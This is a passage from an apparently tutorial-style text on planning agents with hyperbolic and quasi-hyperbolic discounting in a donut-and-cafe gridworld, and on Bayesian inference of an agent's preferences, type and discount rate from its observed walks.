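To decide whether to step into the corridor, the agent must predict what it will do at the junction (0, 4), four steps ahead. The naive agent evaluates that choice at d = 4, so the donut at D2 has a delay of 5 and a value of 1.67, while the cafe has a delay of 8 and a value of 2.67. It therefore expects to walk on to the cafe. This gives the corridor a value of 2.67, the highest in the table, and the agent goes up.

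The sophisticated agent makes the same comparison at d = 0. From the junction, the donut is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5.0, and the cafe is four steps away and worth 24/5 = 4.8, so the agent expects to choose the donut if it reaches the junction. From the start, that donut is worth only 1.67, less than either D1 or the detour, so the agent turns right and takes the detour to the cafe.

The naive agent plans again at every cell, and each time it finds the cafe better until it reaches the junction:

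| Cell | D2 | Cafe by the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (0, 2) | 2.50 | 3.43 |
| (0, 3) | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| (0, 4) | 5.00 | 4.80 |

The walk ends at D2. If V were 19, the agent would change its plan one cell earlier, at (0, 3), where the donut is worth 3.33 and the cafe 3.17. The walk would look the same, because the way to D2 from there is also up.

The sophisticated agent foresees its future choices, but its preferences are still inconsistent. Evans and colleagues note that it avoids tempting states when it can, but otherwise chooses inconsistently. If the designer closes the detour, the agent with V = 24 goes to D1, because 2.00 is more than 1.67. If the designer also removes D1, the agent walks up the corridor and eats at D2 as the naive agent does, but it expects to do so from the first step.

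### The agent that keeps to its plan

The resolute agent needs only one more change to the program. It predicts its next action at d + 1, like the naive agent, but when it really acts it sets the counter to the number of steps it has taken since the start, rather than back to 0.

| Agent | Delay for predicting the next choice | Delay when really acting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | d + 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
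| Resolute | d + 1 | Steps since the start |

At the junction, the resolute agent is at d = 4. It compares 1.67 with 2.67, just as it did when it set out, and walks on to the cafe. The naive agent wrongly expects that it will do the same.

Much of the work on hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning is about an agent that sticks to its initial plan. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, observe that the algorithms they cite for non-exponential discounting mainly compute the policy that is best from the initial self's point of view, which they call a precommitment policy. A programmer who uses such an algorithm to model someone like Alice will get an agent that never gives in.

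The counter that doesn't reset is also easy to leave out. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked the need for policies that depend on time. A resolute agent needs this counter because the right action at the junction depends on whether it has just started there or has already walked four steps. The running grid needs no separate counter, because every walk begins with ten moves and the state already records how many are left.

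### Why exponential discounters never stop at D2

The three agents above share a discount function. If it were exponential, all three would behave alike, and none would end at D2 for any γ between 0 and 1 and any value of the cafe.

From the start, D1 is worth 10γ⁴, more than D2 at 10γ⁵, so the agent enters the corridor only if the cafe beats D1, which means

Vγ⁸ > 10γ⁴, and so Vγ⁴ > 10.

At the junction, the cafe is worth Vγ⁴, which is more than 10. The donut is worth 10γ, which is less than 10, so the agent walks on.

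With V = 24, the agent goes to the cafe if γ is above about 0.80 and to D1 if it is below.

### Behaviour across values of the cafe

With the donut's reward fixed at 10, the grid's thresholds of 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5 donuts correspond to V values of 18, 22 and 25. At the start, taking the corridor to the cafe is worth more than going to D1 if V is above 18, and taking the detour is also worth more than D1 if V is above 22. At the junction, the cafe is worth more than D2 if V is above 25.

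| Cafe's utility V | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | D1 | D1 | D1 |
| 18 to 22 | Cafe by the corridor | D2 | D1 |
| 22 to 25 | Cafe by the corridor | D2 | Cafe by the detour |
| Above 25 | Cafe by the corridor | Cafe by the corridor | Cafe by the corridor |

When V is between 18 and 22, the sophisticated agent walks to the nearest donut, D1, although it would rather eat at the cafe. At V = 20, D1 is worth 2.00 from the start, and the cafe is worth 2.22 by the corridor and 1.82 by the detour. The agent expects to stop at D2 if it takes the corridor, and the detour is worth less than D1.

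An agent in this position would give up some reward to have D2 locked. Locking it raises the most the agent can get from 2.00 to 2.22 when V = 20, and from 2.18 to 2.67 when V = 24. The naive agent would give up nothing in either case, because it expects to walk past D2 anyway. Ericson and Laibson likewise note that people with fully naive beliefs have no preference for commitment.

In this table, the sophisticated agent always does at least as well as the naive one, judged from the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that foresight can also hurt, but showing this here requires a second temptation. Suppose a kiosk with a snack worth 6 opens beside the corridor at (0, 2), and the agent starts at that cell with V = 24. The snack is one step away, so its discounted value is 3.0. The naive agent walks on because the cafe's discounted value is 3.43, but it gives in at D2 and gets a donut worth 10.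 The sophisticated agent knows that it will never get past D2, and the donut's discounted value from (0, 2) is only 2.5, so it takes the snack and ends up with 6, less than the naive agent's 10.

### Definitions that fit any discount function

The recursion defines naive and sophisticated agents through a program. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, instead define all three types as properties of policies, for any discount function. They write V^{π,n}(ξ) for the value of following policy π after the history ξ (the states and actions so far), with discounting starting at delay n instead of 0. Q^{π,n}(ξ, a) is the corresponding value if the agent first takes action a and then follows π, and |ξ| is the number of steps taken so far.

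- A policy is resolute if, after every history, no other policy has a higher V^{π,|ξ|}(ξ).
- A policy is naive if every action it takes after a history ξ is the first action of some policy that maximises V^{π,0}(ξ).
- A policy is sophisticated if every action it takes after a history ξ maximises Q^{π,0}(ξ, a), where π is the policy itself.

The policy π appears on both sides of the last definition because a sophisticated agent's action must be the best one given its later actions, which must satisfy the same condition. Following Strotz, Cao and Wang describe this as a game among the agent's successive selves. The policy is an equilibrium of the game if no self would gain by changing its own action while the later selves stick to the policy.

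Skalse and Abate illustrate the three types with an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, and exercising has a reward of −16, followed one step later by a reward of 30 for its benefits. Going home has a reward of 0. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is the best plan at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, while the naive agent buys it and then goes home. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would not exercise after buying the membership, so it goes home immediately.

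Here the naive agent does worst, because it pays for a gym membership it doesn't use. The same definitions cover this reversal and Alice's, although the gym agent gives up to avoid immediate effort and Alice gives in to an immediate pleasure.

Skalse and Abate also prove that under exponential discounting the three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. A programmer can therefore test the three programs by replacing the hyperbolic discount function with γ^t. If there are no ties and the programs produce different walks, at least one contains a mistake.

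### When such policies exist

A definition that refers to itself might have no solution, but Skalse and Abate show that every episodic problem has at least one deterministic policy of each type. They call a problem episodic if every policy reaches the end within some fixed number of steps. A grid qualifies if its state includes a limit on moves.

Their proof for sophisticated policies also shows how to compute one. A program sorts the states by the longest walk still possible from each. In states where every action ends the episode, it chooses the action with the largest reward. It then moves to states one step further back. The successors of these states already have actions, so the agent's future behaviour is known, and the program only has to choose the best action at delay 0. On the running grid, it starts from states with one move left and works back to those with ten.

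A stationary policy, which assigns one choice to each state regardless of when the agent arrives, is also enough for naive and sophisticated agents, but not always for resolute ones. In an example by Skalse and Abate, a resolute agent chooses in one state between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 a step later. If it starts in that state, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives there after two steps, it still values the rewards as it did at the start, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3.

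The problem is worse when episodes have no fixed length limit. In another of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 and almost certainly face the same choice again two steps later, or it can set out on a long route that ends with a reward of 100. Setting out now is worth 100/30, or 3.33. If the agent expects to set out the next time it has the choice, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so it puts the journey off. If it expects to put the journey off every time, staying is worth only about 3.0, so it should leave now. The agent would depart from either fixed plan if it expected to follow it, so the only sophisticated policies are random ones.

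Every walk in that example ends with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long a walk can be. Cao and Wang study problems that never end and report that there, too, a sophisticated policy without randomness may not exist, even with finitely many states. They add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, which leads to softmax choice. They prove that an equilibrium then exists under their conditions and is unique if discounting is strong enough.

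A natural way to find the equilibrium is to guess a policy, compute each self's best response to it, adopt those responses as the new policy and repeat. Cao and Wang show that this method converges quickly under strong discounting. In their two-state example with weak discounting, it can switch between two policies forever even when the equilibrium is unique. For problems in which the agent only decides when to stop, *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) reaches the sophisticated solution through a sequence of naive ones, each computed from the one before. On a grid with a move limit, one backward pass is enough to find the equilibrium.

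### When there is more than one

Even in an episodic problem, a sophisticated agent may have several policies to choose from. This happens in the running grid when V is exactly 25. At the junction, the donut and the cafe are then both worth 5.0, so the agent is indifferent between them. At the start, it prefers the cafe by the corridor, which is worth 25/9 = 2.78, to the donut at D2, which is worth 1.67.

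Under one sophisticated policy, the agent walks on at the junction and, expecting to do so, takes the corridor at the start. Under another, it takes the detour, which is worth 25/11 ≈ 2.27, because it expects to enter D2 at the junction. The agent correctly predicts its own behavior in both cases. The two policies produce different paths even though the utilities, discount rate and degree of foresight are the same.

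An agent can't settle the matter by mixing the two policies evenly. It would then enter D2 half the times it reached the junction, making the corridor worth (2.78 + 1.67)/2 = 2.22. The detour is worth more, so the agent should never take the corridor, but the mixture takes it half the time. Skalse and Abate prove the general version with a similar four-state example. Resolute and naive policies don't have this problem, because each type has a single set of action values that determines which policies belong to it.

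To get a single answer, Skalse and Abate define a canonical sophisticated policy, which chooses with equal probability among tied actions. Every episodic problem has exactly one such policy. At V = 25, the canonical agent would be equally likely to go either way at the junction, so it takes the detour.

Ties like this occur only when numbers coincide exactly, so a designer can usually avoid them by changing V slightly. In a grid with a move limit, softmax choice also removes the ambiguity, because it gives tied actions equal probabilities and the program computes these probabilities backwards from the last move. The ambiguity can be much harder to avoid in larger economic models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result by Krusell and Smith, who put present-biased savers into a standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria.

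### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Economists usually replace the hyperbola with a simpler function, called quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting, which O'Donoghue and Rabin used. It gives a weight of 1 to the present and βδ^t to anything t steps away, with β and δ between 0 and 1. Ericson and Laibson trace it to Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones. Laibson and others later applied it to how one person values their own present and future. In typical estimates, β is well below 1 and δ is close to 1.

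| Delay | Hyperbola, k = 1 | β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The hyperbola falls by 50 per cent over the first step, 33 per cent over the second and 25 per cent over the third, and its rate of decline keeps shrinking. The β-δ function falls by about a third over the first step and by 5 per cent over every later step.

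Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is easier to compute with because the agent discounts exponentially from the next step onwards, so the program can go back to storing one number per state without tracking the delay. Let W(s) be the value of state s under δ alone, given how the agent will behave there. The agent then chooses the action that maximises its immediate utility plus βδ times the expected W of the next state.

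It also changes what happens on the running grid. At the junction, the donut at D2 is one step away and has weight βδ, while the cafe is four steps away and has weight βδ⁴. Both weights contain β, so it cancels, and the agent compares the two as an exponential discounter with factor δ would. An agent with β-δ discounting never ends at D2 on this map, however small β is, because no reward there is immediate.

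This can be fixed by giving the agent its reward on the move into the shop, which shortens every delay by one step. A donut is then an immediate reward for an agent at the junction. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the agent sets out for the cafe if V is above 12.3, finds the detour worth taking if V is above 13.6, and resists D2 if V is above 16.7. The pattern is the same as in the earlier table, but with different boundaries.

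Skalse and Abate attach rewards to moves in this way, so the choice of convention affects the hyperbolic agents too. With k = 1 and rewards on the move, the boundaries of 18, 22 and 25 become 20, 25 and 40. V = 24 now falls in a different row of the table. The naive agent still ends at D2, but the sophisticated agent goes to D1, because the detour is worth 24/10 = 2.4 and D1 is worth 10/4 = 2.5. Reproducing a published grid therefore requires checking which convention its code uses.

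Most work on partial naivety also uses β-δ discounting. Ericson and Laibson describe a partly naive person as someone who knows they are present-biased but expects their future β to be higher than it will be. A person is sophisticated if this expected value, written β̂, equals β, and fully naive if it equals 1. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) give a recursive system of equations for naive quasi-hyperbolic agents, building on earlier equations for sophisticated ones.

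On the grid, a partially naive agent usually takes the same path as either a sophisticated agent or a fully naive one. With V = 15, the β-δ agent above will give in at D2, because it would resist only if V were above 16.7. If it underestimates its bias only slightly, so that β̂ is below about 0.78, it predicts this and takes the detour, as a sophisticated agent would. With any higher β̂, it expects to resist, walks up the corridor, and gives in, as a fully naive agent would.

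### Adding noise

So far the agents have always taken the action they value most. With V = 24 and k = 1, the naive agent at the junction values entering D2 at 5.0 and walking on at 4.8, so without noise it enters D2 every time. With softmax choice, the odds that it enters D2 instead of walking on are about e^{0.2α}, which is only 1.2 to 1 at α = 1 but 7.4 to 1 at α = 10.

The sophisticated agent's detour is just as fragile. At the start, going right to the detour has a value of 2.18, going left to D1 has a value of 2.00, and going up the corridor to D2 has a value of 1.67. Under softmax with α = 1, the agent goes right 41 per cent of the time, left 34 per cent and up 25 per cent. At α = 10, it goes right 86 per cent of the time and almost never goes up.

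These figures follow Skalse and Abate, who compute the values for an agent that makes no mistakes and then apply softmax to them. In the recursion by Evans and colleagues, the agent expects its later choices to be noisy as well. The two approaches agree closely at α = 10 but not at α = 1. Under this recursion at α = 1, a naive agent at the junction expects to make mistakes on the four steps to the cafe, which lowers the value of continuing from 4.8 to about 4.0. The donut is one step away and keeps its value of 5.0, so the odds in favour of D2 rise from 1.2:1 to 2.7:1.

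The naive agent also overestimates how noisy its later choices will be. Softmax choices are noisier when the options differ less in value, and the agent evaluates its later choices at a long delay, where discounting has made those differences small. At α = 1, it expects that it would turn back 17 per cent of the time if it reached the last cell before the cafe. In that cell, the cafe would be one step away and worth 12, and the agent would actually turn back about 0.25 per cent of the time.

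For the same reason, the same α produces different amounts of noise under different discount functions. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 at the junction values the cafe at 15.7 and the donut at 9.0, and with α = 1 the odds are about 850 to 1 that it walks on. The hyperbolic agents' values are smaller and closer together, so their choices look far more erratic at the same α. To compare the two kinds of agent at a similar level of noise, a designer has to choose α separately for each.

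## Inferring preferences from the observed paths

An observer who has a program for each kind of agent can run it on the map and work out how often it would produce the observed walk. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to turn these frequencies into a probability for each kind of agent. The walker at the fork had only two possible preferences and made a single choice, whereas Alice makes several choices in a row and the observer doesn't know what she likes or how she plans.

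### The list of possible agents

Evans and colleagues write each hypothesis as θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α), where p(s) is the agent's beliefs about the world, U its utilities, Y its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k its discount rate and α its softmax parameter. Bayes' rule applies as it did at the fork, with θ in place of U and the whole walk in place of a single turn.

The result is a joint distribution, so it shows which combinations of utilities, beliefs and discount rates fit the walk. An observer who only wants to know whether Alice prefers the cafe can add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses in which she does.

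An explanation that isn't on the list gets no probability, however good it is. The 2016 list has no resolute agents, for example, so an observer using it would have to attribute a resolute agent's walk past D2 to some other type. The textbook that StampyAI reproduces adds a sixth component, a limit on how many steps ahead the agent looks. A longer list covers more people but also allows more explanations of the same walk.

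Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform prior over a bounded interval. The observer therefore starts out assuming no relation between how impatient people are and how much they like donuts. Even with uniform priors, the observer has to choose where each interval ends, and on the running grid that choice can change what the observer infers.

### The likelihood of a walk

The likelihood of a walk is the product of the softmax probabilities of its steps. The textbook in StampyAI's collection points out that the observer doesn't need the delay counter at this stage, because naive and sophisticated agents both take their actual actions at a delay of 0.

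In one example, the agent walks to D2 on the running grid, with the donut worth 10, V = 24 and k = 1. Forbidding the agent from turning back keeps the sum short and leaves a real choice in only two places, the start and the junction outside D2. Every other step has probability 1.

A naive agent with α = 10 goes up at the start with probability 0.99 and enters D2 at the junction with probability 0.88, so the likelihood of the walk is 0.99 × 0.88, or about 0.87. A sophisticated agent with the same utilities goes up at the start only about once in 200 walks, so the likelihood falls to 0.004. The walk therefore favours the naive agent over the sophisticated one by about 200 to 1. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the first step, because a sophisticated agent that reached the junction would enter D2 as often as a naive one.

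The naive agent's advantage shrinks as α falls. At α = 1, its likelihood is 0.47 × 0.55, or 0.26. Random choice (α = 0) can't be dismissed as an explanation of a short walk. With three directions to choose from at the start and two at the junction, a random agent ends at D2 one time in six.

### Three agents and four walks

The next case has no noise, and V is unknown. The observer thinks that V is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30, and that the agent is equally likely to be naive, sophisticated or patient. The patient agent doesn't discount at all, and a tiny penalty for each step makes it prefer the corridor to the detour. The two hyperbolic agents have k = 1.

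Without noise, each agent's walk depends only on V, so the likelihood of a walk is the fraction of V's range, 10 to 30, for which the agent takes it. The naive agent ends at D2 if V is between 18 and 25, which gives 7/20, or 0.35. The sophisticated agent takes the detour if V is between 22 and 25, which gives 3/20, or 0.15.

| Observed walk | Patient | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at D2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
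| Cafe by the detour | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Ends at D1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cafe by the corridor | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three types have equal priors, so the observer gets the posterior by dividing each entry by the sum of its row. The corridor's row sums to 1.5, so the patient agent's posterior is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The posterior for V comes from the same intervals, weighted by the type probabilities.

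| Observed walk | Patient | Naive | Sophisticated | Possible V | Mean of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at D2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 to 25 | 21.5 |
| Cafe by the detour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 to 25 | 23.5 |
| Ends at D1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 10 to 22 | 15.2 |
| Cafe by the corridor | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10 to 30 | 22.5 |

Before the walk, the observer's mean estimate of V, the cafe's value, is 20. It rises to 21.5 if the observer sees the agent walk to D2 and eat a donut.

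The direct walk to the cafe gives the observer little information about V. It raises the mean to 22.5, but the standard deviation rises slightly, from 5.8 to 6.0. A patient agent would take this walk at any V in the interval, while an impatient one would take it only if V were above 25. The observer doesn't know which kind of agent they are watching, so they can't tell a mild preference from a strong one. The detour reduces the standard deviation to 0.9, since only a sophisticated agent with V in a narrow range would take it.

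### A donut as evidence for the cafe

In this example, the donut is worth 10 and V is never below 10, so the observer assumed from the start that the cafe was better. They learned from the walk how much better it was, but nothing in the walk could have changed their view of which one the agent preferred.

Suppose V is now equally likely to take any value between 0 and 30. The prior probability that the agent prefers the cafe is then 20/30, or 67 per cent. All the agents go to D1 when V is below 10, and the earlier thresholds still apply when V is above 10.

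A walk to D2 raises the probability that the cafe is the better meal from 67 to 100 per cent, because only a naive agent with V between 18 and 25 ends there. A walk to D1 lowers it to 40 per cent. Of the 30 units in V's range, the patient agent goes to D1 over 10, the naive agent over 18 and the sophisticated agent over 22, which makes 50 in all. The cafe is the better meal in 8 of the naive agent's units and 12 of the sophisticated agent's, so the posterior probability is 20/50.

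The agent eats the same kind of donut at both shops, but the observer draws opposite conclusions from the two walks, because someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who recorded only what the agent ate could not distinguish the two walks.

This argument holds only if the two shops are equally good. Suppose the observer suspects that D2 sells a better donut, worth 20 to the agent, while the one at D1 is still worth 10. If the suspicion is right, both hyperbolic agents walk to D2 at every V up to 30. At the start, they discount the better donut to 20/6 = 3.33 and a cafe worth 30 to 30/9, the same amount. The patient agent goes to D2 if V is below 20. The likelihood of ending at D2 is then 80/90, compared with 7/90 if the donuts are the same.

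Let q be the prior probability that D2's donuts are better. The table gives the probability that the agent prefers the cafe to whatever D2 sells.

| q | Before the walk | After a walk to D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 63% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 31% |

Even a suspicion of 1 per cent leaves the observer uncertain, and once q is above about 7 per cent, the walk to D2 counts as evidence against a preference for the cafe. Such small suspicions have this effect because a better donut makes the walk about eleven times as probable as temptation does. Temptation leads to the walk only if the agent is naive and V lies within a band of 7 units.

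The designer of a simulation can keep q at 0 by making the shops identical. An observer of real people has to estimate q by making a judgement about the donuts, and can't infer it from the walk to D2.

### Enumerating the possibilities

Inference in the running example required only the lengths of a few intervals. This doesn't work with noise, because every agent then has some chance of taking every walk and the likelihood varies smoothly with V, k and α. Evans and colleagues replace each continuous parameter with a list of discrete values and go through every combination. This method, called exact enumeration, is exact only for the listed values.

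For each combination, the program does the following:

1. It plans for that agent, storing the probability of every action in every state.
2. It multiplies the stored probabilities along the observed walk.
3. It multiplies the result by the combination's prior.

At the end it adds up all the products and divides each by the total, so that they sum to 1.

A worked example in StampyAI's copy of the textbook uses the procrastination task. The program tests 200 combinations of eight values for the reward of finishing the work (from 0.5 to 8), five for the discount rate k (from 0 to 4), and five for α (from 0.1 to 1,000). The prior gives equal weight to each reward value and to each value of k, but not to each value of α. The nearly random agent with α = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1, and the nearly perfect one with α = 1,000 gets 0.3.

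Two hundred plans take little time to compute on a small map, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because each new parameter multiplies it by the number of values on that parameter's list. The restaurant grid with split meals has six food utilities. Ten values for each, five for k, five for α and two types of discounter give 50 million combinations. Memoization reduces the time each plan takes but not the number of plans. More walks on the same map add almost no computation, because the program can look up their steps in the plans it has already stored.

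Listing fewer values reduces computation, but it is risky when the behaviour of interest occurs only in a narrow range of values. If the observer of the running grid tries V = 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, none of these lies strictly between 22 and 25. Seeing the detour would then give every noiseless hypothesis a likelihood of zero, apart from possible ties at exactly 25. With noise in the model, the program would return an answer, but only by treating a careful plan as a series of mistakes. Twenty values at 10.5, 11.5 and so on up to 29.5 reproduce the likelihoods in the table exactly.

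### The narrow band behind the naive path

Evans and colleagues applied the procedure to Alice's walk, assuming that she knows the neighbourhood and that the two donut stores are identical. They found two possible explanations, that she is very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, the vegetarian cafe must have a higher utility than the donut store, or she would not have set out for the cafe. The difference can't be large, or she would have walked past the store.

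In the version of the paper hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Evans and colleagues plot the two utilities against each other from 0 to 10, and the probable pairs lie in a band where the cafe has somewhat higher utility. The plot holds Alice's type, discount rate and noise fixed. An observer who doesn't know the discount rate k can infer less about the utilities. On the running grid, the band for a naive walk to D2 runs from 16.7 to 20 at k = 0.5, from 18 to 25 at k = 1, and from 18.9 to 30 at k = 2.

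The choice between naivety and noise depends on the prior for the utilities as well as the prior for noise. Suppose the observer considers only two agents, equally likely at first: the noiseless naive agent with k = 1, and the agent that chooses at random and can't turn back. If V is uniform between 10 and 30, their likelihoods of ending at D2 are 0.35 and 0.17 respectively, and the posterior probability of naivety is 68 per cent. If V were instead uniform between 0 and 100, the band would still be 7 units wide but make up only 0.07 of the interval, and the posterior probability of naivety would fall to 30 per cent.

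The walk and the agents are the same as before, but the observer is now less certain how much people like the cafe (V). This makes temptation a worse explanation, because it works for a smaller share of the values the observer considers possible. The random agent's behavior doesn't depend on V, so it explains the walk as well as it did before. Anyone who reports a probability of naivety from a single walk should therefore also give the range of utilities they assumed.

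### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows everything when they consider the walk that takes the long way round to the cafe. The agent could then have set out for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, which is a possible explanation alongside foresight and noise.

The joint posterior connects the agent's belief with its tastes. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, the walk is most plausible when noodles have a high utility, since otherwise the agent would have had no reason to go there. If it thought the shop was closed, the utility of noodles could not have affected the walk, so the observer learns nothing about that utility from it.

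In the running grid, the inference depends heavily on the prior for a false belief. With a closed noodle shop added beside the detour, a fourth agent could like noodles best, wrongly think the shop is open, and settle for the cafe when it finds out. This agent gets a prior of 0.1 and the other three get 0.3 each, with V uniform between 10 and 30 as before. The noodle lover always takes the detour, so its weight is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while the sophisticated agent's is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. An observer who sees the detour is therefore 69 per cent confident that the agent wanted noodles. The two explanations would be equally likely if the noodle lover's prior were about 5 per cent.

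Evans and colleagues mark six values for the belief that the shop is open, from 0.0067 to 1, each about 2.7 times the one before. If their program enumerated these same values with equal weights, then half of the prior goes to agents who think there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the shop is open. A prior spread evenly over the probabilities would put far more weight on agents who expect it to be open, and would favour noodles more.

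The detour also carries information about discounting. Evans and colleagues found that a low utility for the cafe can't explain it at any value of k, because the agent would go straight to the nearer donut store. A very high utility doesn't explain it either unless k is high too, because the agent could have walked past the temptation safely. On the running grid, a sophisticated agent takes the detour when V lies between these limits:

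| k | Lower limit of V | Upper limit of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 25 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 34 |

At k = 0.5 the limits meet, so no agent takes the detour. Above k = 0.5, an agent that discounts more steeply can like the cafe more and still need to avoid D2.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent is sophisticated and thinks k = 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. If V is uniform between 10 and 30, the most probable value after the observer sees the detour is k = 2, at 43 per cent. If V is uniform between 10 and 40, it is k = 4, at 51 per cent. The estimate of the agent's impatience doubles because the wider interval, which allows for a stronger liking for the cafe, includes the part of the k = 4 band above 30.

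### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In their third case, Evans and colleagues used three walks by the same agent. It eats at the donut store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, and the walk to the cafe is the detour. The maps differ between episodes, so the agent doesn't have the same options each time. Counting meals suggests that it prefers donuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.05, that it prefers the cafe. (They also put the same three cases to people, whose answers come later.)

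The grid in the running example allows a similar set of paths. On the first day, a sophisticated agent with V between 22 and 25 takes the detour to the cafe. On the second day the detour is closed, and the agent goes to D1. On the third day D1 is closed as well, and the agent ends at D2. The agent values the cafe more than twice as much as the donut, but it reaches the cafe only on the day when it can avoid passing D2.

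Under this hypothesis, once the observer has seen the detour, the donuts on the other two days add no evidence against a preference for the cafe, because any sophisticated agent that needed the detour would also eat donuts on those days. With V uniform between 0 and 30, the likelihood is 3/30 = 0.1 for both the first day alone and all three days together. Noiseless patient and naive agents would never take the detour.

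A random agent can produce this path. It takes the detour with probability 1/3, goes to D1 on the second day with probability 1/2 and enters D2 on the third with probability 1/2, so the path has probability 1/12, or 0.083, nearly as high as for the sophisticated agent. A random agent's walks don't depend on its tastes, so under that hypothesis the probability that it prefers the cafe stays at 67 per cent. If the observer initially considers the random and sophisticated agents equally likely, the overall probability of preferring the cafe rises from 67 to 85 per cent. If the random agent has a prior of only 10 per cent, the overall probability rises to 97 per cent.

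Evans and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that the probability likewise climbs above 0.59 as they lower the prior probability of high noise. Under their original noise prior, the support for the cafe is fairly weak. If the two foods had the same range of utilities, the probability was one half before any walk, and three walks raised it by nine percentage points. A model can therefore infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often, though in this case with considerable uncertainty.

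A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Because it treated the agent as noisy, its predictions about later walks were also vaguer. An observer can test the two explanations by checking whether the agent takes the same detour whenever it is open, which the model with foresight predicts and the noise model does not.

### Recovering what the designer put in

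These inferences don't show that the program works, because a mistake in the planning code could produce posteriors that look just as reasonable. The standard check is parameter recovery, in which one draws an agent from the prior, simulates its walk, infers its parameters from the walk alone, and compares the estimates with the true values. Repeating this for many agents shows how large the errors are and which agents the method confuses.

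For the running example, the recovery rates follow from the table of likelihoods with V between 10 and 30. Suppose the observer always names the most probable type after one walk. They correctly identify every patient agent, because all patient agents walk straight to the cafe. They recognise a naive agent only when it ends at D2, which happens 35 per cent of the time. They mistake it for a sophisticated agent when it ends at D1 and for a patient agent when it ends at the cafe. They correctly identify 75 per cent of sophisticated agents and 70 per cent of agents overall.

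The overall figure hides the poor result for naive agents, the type the grid was built to study. A designer should therefore list the recovery rates by type, and can then look for a second map that separates the types the observer confuses on the first. The observer can't tell some pairs of agents apart on the first map, however many walks it sees.

The simulation also tests whether the probabilities are right. The observer calculates a posterior probability of 60 per cent that an agent walking to D1 is sophisticated, so 60 per cent of the simulated agents that walk there should be sophisticated. If the true share is 45 per cent, either the program has a mistake or the simulated agents weren't drawn from the prior used in the calculation.

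### Forgetful agents in a T-maze

A recent recovery study, *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), simulates an agent that changes course for a different reason, its faulty memory. The agent moves through a T-maze, a small grid with a hallway that leads to two arms. An object such as a ball lies in a room at the bottom. Entering either arm ends the episode, but only the arm marked with the same object gives a reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and falls towards 0.1 as the agent takes more steps. The agent sees only the cells around it, so it has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm.

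At every step, each of the agent's memories of the object has a fixed probability of being lost, and the agent plans as well as it can given this forgetting. With a forgetting rate of 0, it takes one step down, sees the object and goes directly to the correct arm. At 0.4, a single memory has only about a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, so the agent learns to collect several before it leaves. At 0.7, it sometimes sets off, forgets what it saw and goes back to check. At 1, it guesses an arm without looking.

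The agent that goes back has dropped its plan without seeing anything new, as Alice does outside the donut store. Its utilities and patience stay the same, but its belief about where the reward is has changed. No setting of k could describe the study's agents.

An observer of this agent sees where it goes but not what it remembers. The number of possible memory histories grows with every step, so the program can't go through them all. Zhu and colleagues instead use a particle filter, which keeps a limited sample of hypotheses and reweights it as evidence arrives. They keep a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each rate, a set of guesses about the agent's current memories. After every action, the program updates the guesses, calculates how probable the action was under each, and gives more weight to the guesses that made it more probable. They trained the policy for each forgetting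 rate in advance because training is too slow to repeat during inference.

The experiment used eleven true rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with a uniform prior over the same values and five random seeds. After the observer had watched 100 steps, spread over several episodes, the posterior mean was off by 0.0087 on average, with a standard error of 0.0035. An observer who ignored the walks and always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.27 on average. The error had fallen by 90 per cent from its first-step value at step 45 and by 95 per cent at step 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three episodes.

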